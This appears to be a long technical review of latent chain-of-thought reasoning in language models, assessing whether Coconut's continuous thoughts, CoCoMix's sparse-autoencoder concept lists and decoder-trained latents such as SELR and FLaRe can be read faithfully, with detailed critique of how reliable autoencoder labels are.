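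The researchers tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts by training it on data with misleading patterns. In one version, option C was correct 75% of the time. After this training, about 70% of the model's mistakes on a balanced test were wrong choices of C, compared with about 30% after training on the original data. In another version, each training question came with a passage that was about the correct answer but didn't state it. Accuracy was close to 100% when test questions had such a passage, 13% when they had none, and near zero when the passage was about a wrong answer.

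Coconut clearly learns these shortcuts, but any model trained on such data might do the same, and the paper includes no separate model trained on the same data with written reasoning. The closest comparison is the first pass through the training data, when Coconut still reasons in writing. The misleading passages caused about 20% of errors at that stage and nearly all errors from the second pass on. Coconut started using continuous thoughts just as it began its second pass through the biased data, so either could be responsible for the increase.

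Cui and colleagues show more clearly that training determines whether the answer depends on the thoughts. Adding noise to ordinary Coconut's thoughts on ProsQA left accuracy at 97.8%. They then changed the training in two ways. Later stages reused data from earlier ones, and early stages scored the model only on the next step, not on the remaining steps or the answer. After both changes, accuracy was 93.6% with clean thoughts and 4.4% with noisy ones. Neither change alone had nearly as large an effect.

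The model evidently came to depend on its thoughts, which lowered its score by 4 points. But a score of 4.4% is far below chance, which means that noise usually stopped the model from naming either option. We can't determine from that score whether the thoughts contained the steps.

### How thoughts can be steerable and still not matter much

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* describes thoughts as "steerable, semantic reasoning blueprints". Two kinds of small edit to an early thought each changed at least twice as many answers as removing all the thoughts did. The paper also reports that edits based on its findings improve accuracy without retraining.

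These results are compatible because the edits are designed to promote the answer. One rotates the thought towards a vector that supports the answer, and the other follows the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely. Such an edit can work even on a thought that normally contributes little, just as a small, carefully chosen change to an image can alter a classifier's output. The paper's main results include no random edits of the same size. The researchers also did not change an intermediate value and predict the new answer, which a blueprint would allow.

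Other differences explain much of the remaining disagreement. Thoughts matter least on ProsQA, where a model can find the answer while it reads the question, and more in arithmetic. CODI's thoughts affect answers more than Coconut's do in the twin test, perhaps because CODI learns to match the hidden states of a model that has just written out the solution. Coconut's thoughts also seem to matter less in Llama than in GPT-2. According to Aswal and colleagues' summary, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which studies Coconut and CODI on models of up to 4 billion parameters, reports that influence varies between steps, so an experiment that edits only one thought could miss it.

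The disagreement over whether latent thoughts carry a plan is harder to explain away. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* interprets its transplants of thoughts between problems as transferring a "reasoning plan", because they scored higher than written reasoning on a measure of movement towards the other problem's answer (48.3% against 30.0%). But the transplants changed very few answers. If the model followed a plan in these thoughts, replacing them should have changed most answers, as it did with written reasoning. The result fits much better with the view that these models mostly answer from the question.

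It's also unclear what Dilgren and Wiegreffe's recovered solutions mean. They suggest that the models often carry out the expected solution, but Aswal and colleagues' controls show that similar numbers also appear in models with no continuous thoughts. The GPT-2 version of Coconut is the best candidate for a model whose solutions are both readable and used, because the searches worked best on it and copying its thoughts strongly affected arithmetic. The twin test could resolve this for that model, but the published results cover only Llama.

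## What does CoCoMix let a reader see?

Unlike Coconut, CoCoMix comes with a readout. During pretraining, the model learns to predict units of a sparse autoencoder, and a reader can look up what each unit seems to stand for.

### How a sparse autoencoder takes a hidden state apart

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything by themselves. A property such as "this text is about food" usually corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern across many of the numbers. A model can use more directions than the hidden state has numbers, and the directions then have to overlap, which makes the hidden state ambiguous.

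Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and the model used three directions:

food = (1, 0)  quantity = (−0.5, 0.87)  damage = (−0.5, −0.87)

The state (2, 0) could be two parts food, or it could be three parts food, one part quantity and one part damage, which add up to the same two numbers. A sparse autoencoder allows only a few concepts to be active at once, so it would favor food alone.

CoCoMix uses an autoencoder that other researchers had already trained on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. For a hidden state h, it computes

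c_pre = E(h)

c = TopK(c_pre)

ĥ = D(c)

The encoder E linearly maps GPT-2's hidden state h, which has 768 numbers, to 32,768 units. TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder D maps the result back to 768 numbers, ĥ. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and ĥ, so the units have to capture whatever best rebuilds h.

This training does not assign meanings to the units. People or another language model label them afterwards, and researchers disagree about how reliable those labels are.

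### How the units become training targets

Tack and colleagues use these units to train a new model in five steps:

1. Run GPT-2 on the training text, take the hidden state at the sixth of its 12 layers and pass it through the autoencoder.
2. Score each unit's influence on GPT-2's prediction of the true next token. The score multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that activation: a = c_pre ⊙ ∇_c [−log p(next token)]. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit.
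3. Take the four units with the highest scores as labels. A linear layer M in the new model gives every unit a score, z_t = M h_t, and training rewards high scores for the four labels.
4. Keep the 32 highest scores and compress them into one vector, the continuous concept: ĉ_t = W · TopK(z_t) + b.
5. Insert this vector after the hidden state it came from, so that the remaining layers process the sequence h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on.

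The concept loss in step 3 is

L_concept = −(1/4) · Σ_(i in labels) log softmax(z_t)_i

and the full training loss is the ordinary next-token loss plus 0.1 times L_concept. The finished model no longer needs GPT-2 or the autoencoder, because it predicts the units from its own hidden states.

### What appears beside each word

At each position, a reader can get a ranked list of up to 32 unit numbers with their scores. The paper labels six units, including 23843 ("site address related"), 15687 ("year/month related") and 8984 ("aggressive tone"). To read a whole list, someone would have to label many of the other 32,762 units.

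The order of the list has a less obvious meaning than it seems. If q_i is the probability that unit i is one of the four labels, the concept loss is lowest when the model gives it

p_i = q_i / 4

A unit that is certain to be among the four therefore gets 25%, whether its influence on the next token is large or barely enough to qualify. The unit with the highest percentage is the one most likely to be among the four, and it may not be the one with the most influence.

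The list also doesn't show whether a unit makes the next token more or less likely. As written, the formula in step 2 gives an active unit a high score if it makes the true next token *less* likely, because it uses the gradient of the loss. Tack and colleagues describe the selected units as useful for prediction, so the sign may be a mistake in the formula. A unit on the list may also have been inactive in GPT-2, because the score uses the activations before TopK so that it can include units that TopK switched off.

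A bigger limitation is that the list contains only topics, not statements about them. In the egg problem, the list beside "make" might read "quantities, food" whether the model was about to write "12" or "10".

Units could in principle be more specific than topics. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests autoencoders against concepts that pair a word with its grammatical position, such as "actor" as a subject or "see" as a verb. Such units would distinguish "the actor sees the doctor" from "the doctor sees the actor", even though both sentences share the topics "actor", "doctor" and "seeing". But TopK autoencoders, the type that CoCoMix uses, matched these concepts less well than autoencoders trained specifically to find them. Even units that matched the concepts perfectly would only show a reader what a sentence says and wouldn't explain why the model wrote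 it.

### What passes beside the concept vector

CoCoMix's concept vectors cover only a small part of the computation, because the ordinary hidden states continue through the network beside them.

Researchers have studied a similar layout in image classifiers for years. A concept bottleneck model first predicts readable concepts, such as "whiskers" and "tail", and then predicts the answer, "cat", from those concepts alone. Many later versions add a side channel, an unlabeled vector that carries extra information from the input to the answer. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that such a model could ignore its concepts and rely completely on the side channel.

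In CoCoMix, the hidden states at the word positions act as the side channel, and they can carry far more information than the concepts. A choice of 32 units out of 32,768 holds at most about 360 bits. In the 386-million-parameter model, each hidden state has 1,024 numbers, or 16,384 bits at 16 bits each.

The side channel also contains everything the concept vector does, because the model computes ĉ_t from h_t alone and passes h_t on to the later layers as well. Those layers could extract the same information from h_t directly, so the concept vector only presents a small part of h_t in labeled form. This resembles a linear probe, except that the model trains with it and receives its output.

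The model predicts the concepts partway through its layers, which reduces coverage further. The two larger models do this at layer 6 of 24. A model could represent the topic "quantities" at layer 6 and do the subtraction at layer 15, where there is no readout.

The list can include only concepts for which GPT-2's autoencoder has a unit. The largest CoCoMix model has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2. Tack and colleagues present its ability to learn from such a small model as a strength, which it is for training. But it also limits what a reader can see, because the steps that only the larger model can carry out are the least likely to have their own units.

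The labeled channel may also carry information that its labels don't show. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats side channels as one form of leakage and describes another in which a concept's value carries more information than its label implies. CoCoMix seems open to both. Only four units per position serve as labels, but 32 scores go into the vector, and the next-token loss helps shape all of them. The exact strength of "food" could carry information unrelated to food, and a reader would see only the word "food" and a number.

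### How to measure reliance on a side channel

Debot and Marra propose a simple measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score. They replace the side channel with a value that doesn't depend on the input and count how often the model's prediction stays the same:

SIS = share of inputs x for which y(x) = ȳ(x)

Here y is the normal prediction and ȳ is the prediction with the side channel disabled. They find that existing models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on their side channels, and that a penalty on the difference between the two predictions reduces this reliance. They also warn that showing that a model uses its concepts is a weaker result than showing that it doesn't need the side channel.

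Nobody appears to have computed this score for CoCoMix, but it would almost certainly be low. If the word positions were disabled, the later layers would receive only the concept vectors. A unit for web addresses could indicate that an address is likely to come next, but not which one.

A different design shows what a more complete account looks like. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, place a concept module at the very end of an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B. The module splits the last hidden state into three parts, and the score of each possible token y splits in the same way:

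score(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The first part, k̂, combines concepts from a library of over 33,000 with human-readable labels. The second, û, combines about three times as many concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The split is exact because only the final linear layer follows. CoCoMix can't have an equivalent split because its concepts pass through 18 more layers, where they mix with the words.

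In Steerling-8B, the two concept parts account for 87.6% of the total size of these terms. A reader can interpret less than this figure suggests, because it includes the unlabeled concepts. It also describes only the last step, not how the model arrived at its concepts. Removing ε would have raised the figure to 100% by construction, but the team kept ε because removing it reduced the model's ability too much in a smaller trial.

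Madsen and colleagues also take a precaution against leakage that the CoCoMix paper doesn't describe. For part of the training, they replace the predicted concepts with the correct ones, so that the model can't rely on private information in the predicted values.

### Does the model use its concepts?

The ablations in the CoCoMix paper give some indirect evidence. Tack and colleagues trained versions of a 69-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens and compared how well each version predicted text.

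| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept prediction without insertion | Modest improvement over ordinary training |
| Insertion without the concept loss | Little effect, despite the extra parameters |
| Prediction and insertion together | Larger improvement than either alone |
| Concept vector added to the hidden state | Better than ordinary training, worse than insertion |
| Learned pause tokens in place of concept vectors | Worse than CoCoMix |
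| GPT-2's hidden state as the target in place of units | Worse than CoCoMix |

Predicting the units helps as a training signal even if later layers never receive them, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on the readable channel. Inserting the vectors helps further, which suggests that later layers use them. The pause-token result supports this, because a similar amount of extra computation alone didn't help as much.

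Like Coconut's ablations, these comparisons are between separately trained models, so they don't show how much any one model depends on its concepts. The paper doesn't report deleting the concept vectors from a trained model or replacing them with vectors from another text. Tests of this kind cast doubt on Coconut's decoded thoughts.

Besides performing better, insertion makes such tests easier. An inserted vector has its own position in the sequence, so researchers could measure how much later words attend to it. If the model instead adds the vector to a hidden state, the two merge immediately and are harder to follow through the later layers.

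Tack and colleagues also examined the weights of the compression layer W in the 386-million-parameter model. Each unit has its own column in W, and the column's length determines how strongly the unit can affect the concept vector. About 1,900 units (5.8%) had columns shorter than 0.01. The model can still list these units, but they contribute almost nothing to what the later layers receive. Tack and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to give little weight to unhelpful concepts from the weaker model.

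Those units can mislead someone reading the list. A reader could easily filter them out by multiplying each score by the length of the unit's column, which gives the size of the unit's contribution to ĉ_t. The remaining 94.2% can affect the vector but may not affect the output, because later layers may ignore the directions they contribute to. The share of units the model doesn't use is therefore at least 5.8%.

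### Steering by raising a concept

The paper's main evidence that the concepts match their labels comes from steering, which means changing a unit's score while the model generates text. Tack and colleagues multiplied the scores of chosen units by factors between −10 and 10 and read the resulting text. They did the same with the matching unit in GPT-2's autoencoder to check for a similar effect.

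In the best-known example, the 386-million-parameter CoCoMix model was given the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the". Without steering, it continued with a vague remark about a ticketing system. When the team raised the "site address" unit, the model wrote about a website and named Ticketmaster.com. GPT-2 also produced a web address when they raised the same unit. This is evidence that the CoCoMix model learned to use the unit in roughly the same sense as GPT-2.

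The paper shows eight steered outputs from CoCoMix, and six of them clearly fit the label. Raising "$ dollar" produced a price, for example, and raising "politics/law" produced a passage about White House policy. Tack and colleagues count the other two as successes, but neither clearly fits. Raising "Phone" after the prompt "Latent concept modeling is a" produced text about data in a relational database that didn't mention phones. The output for "aggressive tone" was "thing? I'm not sure what is going on here", which sounds more puzzled than aggressive.

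These are examples, not a measurement. The paper doesn't say how the team chose the six units or how many others it tried. It reports no success rate, no comparison with randomly chosen units and no score for how often the model predicts the right concepts. Steering also pushes a unit well beyond its usual range, so an effect at ten times the normal score doesn't show that the unit influences the text under normal conditions.

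Madsen and colleagues give an example of one possible measurement. They picked 72 concepts at random and had a language model give the resulting texts separate scores from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and for quality. The table gives the average scores for a version of Steerling-8B from late in pretraining.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
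| Concept's label and description in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Concept raised inside the model | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Amplifying a concept inside the model made it slightly more prominent in the output than asking for it in the prompt did, but the text was much worse. The team concluded that this version didn't steer reliably. A few well-chosen examples could easily have made the results look better, which is a reason to be cautious about CoCoMix's eight examples.

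The ICLR 2026 version of the CoCoMix paper still says in its abstract that the method allows "direct inspection and modification of the predicted concept". This is true in that anyone can print the list of predicted concepts and change the numbers. No later study appears to have measured how accurately the list describes what a CoCoMix model is doing, or whether it helps people predict the model's output.

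### A readable channel that came with a gain

CoCoMix performed better than ordinary training, although readable designs often perform worse. The 1.38-billion-parameter model needed about 43 billion fewer training tokens (21.5%) to predict text as well as an ordinary model trained on 200 billion. In a shorter run of 20 billion tokens, it averaged 49.7% on five tests of commonsense and basic science, compared with 48.7% for ordinary training and 49.1% for a model trained to imitate GPT-2's word probabilities.

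CoCoMix needs less training text, but not necessarily less computation. After layer 6, the model processes two vectors for every token, so each token takes 6 + 18 × 2 = 42 passes through a layer instead of 24. Even with 21.5% fewer tokens, the total computation would be higher, although the comparison model's layers were slightly wider. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that CoCoMix uses more computation per token than ordinary training.

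A strict bottleneck lowers accuracy because it blocks any information that its concepts can't express. CoCoMix avoids this loss by adding a labeled channel and leaving the unlabeled one open. However, its labels have low coverage because information can still pass through the unlabeled channel.

Later work suggests that the gain doesn't depend on the labels. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConceptLM, a model trained to predict one concept for every four tokens. Its concepts are combinations of learned codes with no human labels. In experiments with GPT-2 models, ConceptLM matched the largest ordinary model with 76% of the training tokens or 63% of the parameters.

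ConceptLM and the larger model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* add their predicted concepts to the hidden states, whereas CoCoMix keeps them at separate positions. Developers who want only the performance can therefore drop the labels, which would leave a reader without even the list of topics.

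## How reliable are sparse-autoencoder concepts as labels?

A label such as "site address related" briefly summarizes when a unit in GPT-2's autoencoder is active. Reading a CoCoMix model's list of concepts means trusting that each summary is right, that the unit stands for something GPT-2 uses, and that the CoCoMix model learned to use it in the same way. Researchers have tested labels and units extensively, but mostly within a single model.

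### How a unit gets its label

An autoencoder has too many units for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each unit is active.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages that activate the unit, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed.
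3. Ask it for a short description of what the passages have in common.
4. Give the description to a scoring model and test whether it can tell new passages that activate the unit from passages that don't.

A unit's label depends on which passages are used to write it. Labels based only on the passages that activate the unit most strongly are concise and specific, but they fit its weaker activations less well. Labels based on the full range of activations can be too vague to mean much. Tack and colleagues don't explain how they made CoCoMix's six labels, so readers can't tell whether "site address related" also fits that unit's weaker activations.

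There are several ways to score a label. Paulo and colleagues compared five of them with human ratings of 81 labels.

| Score | What the scoring model does | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts the unit's strength at each token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks out the passages that activate the unit | 0.59 |
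| Surprisal | Measures whether the label makes those passages easier to predict | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Compares a vector for the label with a vector for each passage | 0.32 |

A label that is much too broad can also score high, because these tests typically use equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Suppose a unit is active in 1 passage out of 100, and its label fits 90% of the active passages and 10% of the inactive ones. The label would score 90% on a balanced test. But in 1,000 ordinary passages, it would fit 9 active ones and 99 inactive ones, so the unit would be inactive in 11 out of 12 passages that the label fits.

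### Units that stay silent

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for units that stay silent on text that should activate them. They had a language model write new texts similar to each unit's examples, then counted how many activated the unit. Of 1,347 units with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched texts don't seem to explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a unit as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

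Those 82 units are 6% of the well-labeled ones, but the true share may be higher. The researchers had to exclude rare units and units that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled.

One known cause of unreliable labels is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found in every language-model autoencoder they tested (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). In one autoencoder, a unit was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A second unit, specific to "short", carried the first-letter information instead. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the second unit, that unit no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

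Absorption happens because training rewards the autoencoder for using few units. Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for "short". The autoencoder can represent the word in two ways:

separate units: 1 · g + 1 · s (two active units)

absorbed: 1 · (g + s) (one active unit)

The hidden state is the same with or without absorption, but the absorbed version needs one unit fewer. CoCoMix's autoencoder always keeps 32 units, so absorption would free one for something else. In the egg problem, an "eggs" unit could absorb "food", which would do little harm because a reader who sees "eggs" can infer "food". Absorption would be worse for someone monitoring the "aggressive tone" unit, which might not activate on insults that have their own units.

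A general unit can also fail to activate in only a small, arbitrary share of cases, or several specific units can jointly represent the general concept. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, therefore extends the original measure to partial absorption.

Absorption may not be the whole explanation. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data in which some concepts occurred only together with others. In theory, the best solution merges such concepts, but none of the 200 runs merged them or recovered the full set of true concepts. Most units were only loosely aligned with any true concept, even though the autoencoders reproduced the data almost perfectly.

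### What a synonym changes

The list of concepts that a sparse autoencoder finds in a sentence can change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by having a language model replace one word of a sentence with a synonym, in 50 different ways. Across five pairs of model and autoencoder, only 66–73% of the active units stayed the same after the replacement.

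However, when Li and colleagues tracked the most active units individually, a synonym never switched any of them off. The changes must therefore have been among less active units. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since synonyms differ in tone and some units respond to particular words.

If GPT-2's autoencoder behaved similarly, swapping one word for a synonym would replace about 10 of its 32 active units. CoCoMix uses only four units per position as training targets, which may avoid some of this instability. But the model's own list has 32 entries, and most of the lower ones are probably best ignored.

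### Different seeds, different units

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a "seed". If the units were a model's true concepts, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a unit in the other autoencoder. Only 42% of units were shared for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B. TopK autoencoders, the type CoCoMix uses, depended more on the seed than an older type did.

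A unit can have a convincing label even when a second autoencoder has no matching unit. One unit for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a label score of 0.87, but its nearest counterpart responded to short pieces of longer words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied TopK autoencoders trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, a case much closer to CoCoMix's. With 32 active units, as in CoCoMix, 62% of units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 5% reappeared in almost none. These figures are more reassuring than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because the test required only the decoder directions to match. However, CoCoMix's autoencoder has twice as many units as the ones tested, which tends to reduce the overlap between runs.

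Removing the unstable units changed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable units. CoCoMix chooses its training targets by their influence on the next token, so most of those targets are probably stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable units from different runs cover much the same region of the hidden-state space but divide it differently. An accurate label for a unit in one run may therefore have no counterpart in another. In CoCoMix, the label of unit 23843 may be accurate, but another seed would have given the model a somewhat different set of concepts to learn.

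### Good labels for random units

A good label score shows that a description matches a unit's activity, not that the model uses the unit. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also got high label scores from an autoencoder trained on a GPT-2 that had never learned any language. But few of its units reappeared with other seeds, so checking for stability exposes a problem that label scores miss.

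Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known concepts to see how many the autoencoders would find. When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while three other types recovered almost none. When some were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. These results support CoCoMix's choice of a TopK autoencoder, but they suggest that a broad topic such as "quantities" is more likely to have a unit than a rare step in a calculation.

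### Weak results on practical tasks

Autoencoders could still be useful even if their units are imperfect. In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by tricks that the detector hadn't seen in training. An ordinary linear probe on the hidden states scored above 0.999 on the new tricks, where 1 is perfect. The best single unit did much worse and couldn't even fit the training examples. Combinations of about 20 units fitted those examples but did worse than the linear probe on the new tricks.

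The autoencoder causes part of the problem by discarding information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the hidden state also did worse on the new tricks than a probe trained on the original. Smith and colleagues made autoencoder research a lower priority, although they don't consider autoencoders useless. The units had helped them notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions, a difference that a probe could have exploited. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could reveal similar flaws in data.

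The best reply is *Position*, a position paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They accept that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, such as harmful intent, but argue that they are especially good at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. They argue that this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. The distinction seems right, since a linear probe needs labeled examples of what it is meant to detect.

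CoCoMix gets less of this benefit than an ordinary autoencoder would, because its concept list can't include concepts that only the larger model has learned. For a known concern, such as aggressive text, a linear probe on the CoCoMix model's own hidden states might well work better than that list.

### From the teacher's units to the student's predictions

A label that accurately describes a unit of the teacher model, GPT-2, may not accurately describe the new student model's predictions for that unit. We can call this label drift.

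Training works against drift by giving the student many examples of at least the common units. Four targets at each of 200 billion positions come to about 24 million examples per unit on average. The risk of drift is greater for rare units and for text unlike the training data. It would also grow if developers later fine-tuned the model without the concept loss, because nothing would then tie the predictions to GPT-2's units.

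Some mismatch comes from the training target. Labels usually describe where a unit is active, but the student learns to predict where that unit is among the four most *influential*. GPT-2's address unit, for example, might be active throughout a web address but influential only just before it begins. Tack and colleagues also tried the most active units as targets. These would have fitted such labels better, but choosing by influence made training 17.5% more efficient.

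The text that activates a unit can differ considerably from the unit's effect on what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues describe a unit in another model that made the model write words about reputation, although the passages that activated the unit were hard to summarize. On average, units whose activity was harder to describe had effects that were slightly easier to describe.

The steering examples are only weak evidence of how much the labels drift. When Tack and colleagues raised the "Phone" unit after a prompt about tickets, both models wrote about iPhones. After another prompt, CoCoMix wrote about a database and GPT-2 wrote about an Android device, which could be drift or an unlucky sample. When they raised the "aggressive tone" unit, GPT-2's text didn't sound aggressive either, so that label may already be wrong for GPT-2.

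If the student has learned a concept that the teacher lacked, the list will still contain 32 labels, with no visible gap. Those labels may or may not be related to the missing concept.

### How to test for drift

A direct test would compare the two models on text that neither has seen:

1. Record where each of GPT-2's units is influential, and what score the student gives the same unit at those positions and elsewhere.
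2. Measure how well the student's scores separate the two groups of positions.
3. Collect the passages where each model's score for the unit is highest, and have people judge whether the label fits, without telling them which model a passage came from.
4. Repeat the judgments with labels taken from other units, to see how often a wrong label seems to fit.

A label has drifted if it fits GPT-2's passages but not the student's, and it was already poor if it fits neither. The human judgments are necessary because GPT-2 may be wrong in some of the disagreements. For example, a larger student could recognize a web address that GPT-2 missed.

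Tack and colleagues don't report this comparison, and their few steering examples are no substitute for it.

To find the concepts that GPT-2 lacked, researchers would have to train a new autoencoder on the student's hidden states. The two models' hidden states have different sizes, so researchers would have to match units by the passages that activate them, not by their directions. They would also need to train a second autoencoder on the student with another seed, because some units would fail to match even within the same model.

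## Can latent reasoning be trained to stay readable?

Probes can find only what a model happens to store in a readable form. Developers who want more can make readable text part of the training objective, as several groups outside Meta have done.

### Training through the decoder

Meta's LCMs learn to predict vectors close to the next sentence's embedding. For SONAR-LLM, Dragunov and colleagues instead trained a model on the words that the SONAR decoder produces from its prediction. The loss for one sentence is

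L = −Σ_i log p(w_i | ê, w₁, …, w_(i−1))

Here ê is the predicted embedding, w_i is the i-th token of the real next sentence, and p is the probability that the decoder gives this token. Training works backwards through the decoder, from the words to the 1,024 numbers in ê and then to the weights θ of the model that predicted them:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂ê · ∂ê/∂θ

The decoder's own weights stay frozen, so the model has to learn to produce vectors that the decoder can already read.

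With squared error, ∂L/∂ê is 2(ê − x), where x is the real embedding, so the loss penalizes errors of the same size equally in every direction. The word loss penalizes an error according to how it changes the text. A small error that turns "twelve eggs" into "ten eggs" raises the loss sharply, while a larger one that leaves the words unchanged adds nothing to it.

The table compares the largest models the team trained. GPT-4o rated the stories from 0 to 10, and the other two columns show overlap with a reference text.

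| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Next sentence of a story | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 39.4 | 19.3 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 39.4 | 15.5 |
| LCM with diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 | 31.2 | 10.1 |
| LCM with squared error | 2.1 | 1.3 | 26.1 | 7.8 |

SONAR-LLM is much better than both LCM variants and matches the ordinary model at predicting a single sentence, though it still writes worse stories.

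However, the loss rewards correct text whether or not it explains later steps. Like an LCM, the model trains on the embeddings of real earlier sentences, so its prediction of one sentence never affects the loss on later ones. In the egg problem, the loss would reward "Three rows of four eggs make twelve eggs" and "Seven eggs are left" separately, even if the second sentence didn't rely on the first. Ordinary training on written solutions has the same weakness.

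The decoder also receives the real words so far and may predict "twelve" from them, so the loss can be low even if the number isn't in the vector. The vector can also hold extra content in directions that don't affect the decoder's output, because this loss doesn't penalize such content as squared error would have.

The frozen decoder seems to limit how accurately the model can retrieve numbers. When Dragunov and colleagues trained the decoder along with the model, summaries didn't improve noticeably, but accuracy at retrieving exact numbers from long texts rose from 21.6% to 41%. However, after this training, outsiders can no longer rely on the public SONAR decoder to read the model's vectors.

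*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) instead trains sentence vectors only to help predict later words, so the vectors don't have to decode into anything. The model writes ordinary words, stores one vector for each finished sentence and uses up to 40 of these vectors while writing the next. It is more efficient than GPT-2, which would need roughly 33–42% more parameters to reach the same loss.

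### Models that translate their own thoughts

Training with a decoder can also give Coconut-style thoughts a defined meaning. *SIM-CoT* (2025) trains a decoder to write the k-th step of a solution from the k-th thought, then removes the decoder after training to save time. Anyone who kept it could use it to read the thoughts, since they were trained to be decoded this way.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes two drawbacks of a separate decoder. The written steps no longer directly train the language-model head that produces the answer. The decoder also trains with the correct earlier words as input, which it won't have when it generates text on its own.

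*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate decoder by training one model both to reason in latent thoughts and to explain them. Its method, SELR, adds a loss on the answer, given the question and the thoughts, to a loss on the written solution, given only the thoughts and a request to explain them. Because the model isn't given the question when it explains, the thoughts have to contain whatever the explanation needs.

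Using Llama-3.2-1B, SELR answered 42.5% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 30.8% for Coconut and 64.1% for written reasoning. The explanation loss seems to help accuracy. A simpler version of SELR scored 35.0% with the loss and 34.0% without it. Dropping the loss from the first stage of the full version lowered accuracy from 42.5% to 38.0%.

The evidence for faithfulness is weaker. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the model's answers to questions about images. The average was about 0.5 when the answer was right and about 0.26 when it was wrong. They take the gap as a sign that the text reflects genuine reasoning. But readers most need to know what the model did when its answer is wrong, and the decoded text usually didn't fit the wrong answers. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the answer depended on the decoded reasoning,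 because the model could derive each separately from the question.

### Thoughts that decode into a whole solution

Ouali and colleagues, who devised the twin test, also developed a method called FLaRe. They first train an autoencoder to compress a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each and to reconstruct the solution from them. They then freeze the autoencoder and train a second model to generate such vectors from random noise, given the question, and to answer from them. The second model can answer without turning the vectors back into text, so readers can decode them only when they want an explanation.

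In their reading test, a thought passes if it shows every intermediate result of the standard solution in the right order. For FLaRe, the results must appear in the decoded solution. The older methods have no decoder, so the researchers took the top token from the language-model head for each thought. The table also includes the twin test, in which the model receives its own thoughts about a copy of the question with one number changed. "Solvable pairs" are those where the model answers both questions correctly without this substitution. All figures are percentages.

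| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Passes reading test | Answer follows twin, all pairs | Answer follows twin, solvable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 59.3 | – | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| FLaRe before self-training | 55.3 | 46.0 | 39.7 | 91.4 |
| FLaRe after self-training | 59.1 | 48.6 | 37.3 | 76.1 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 38.5 | 31.8 | 68.4 |
| PCCoT | 54.1 | 7.8 | 27.7 | 62.3 |
| Coconut | 36.0 | 19.1 | 7.3 | 19.2 |

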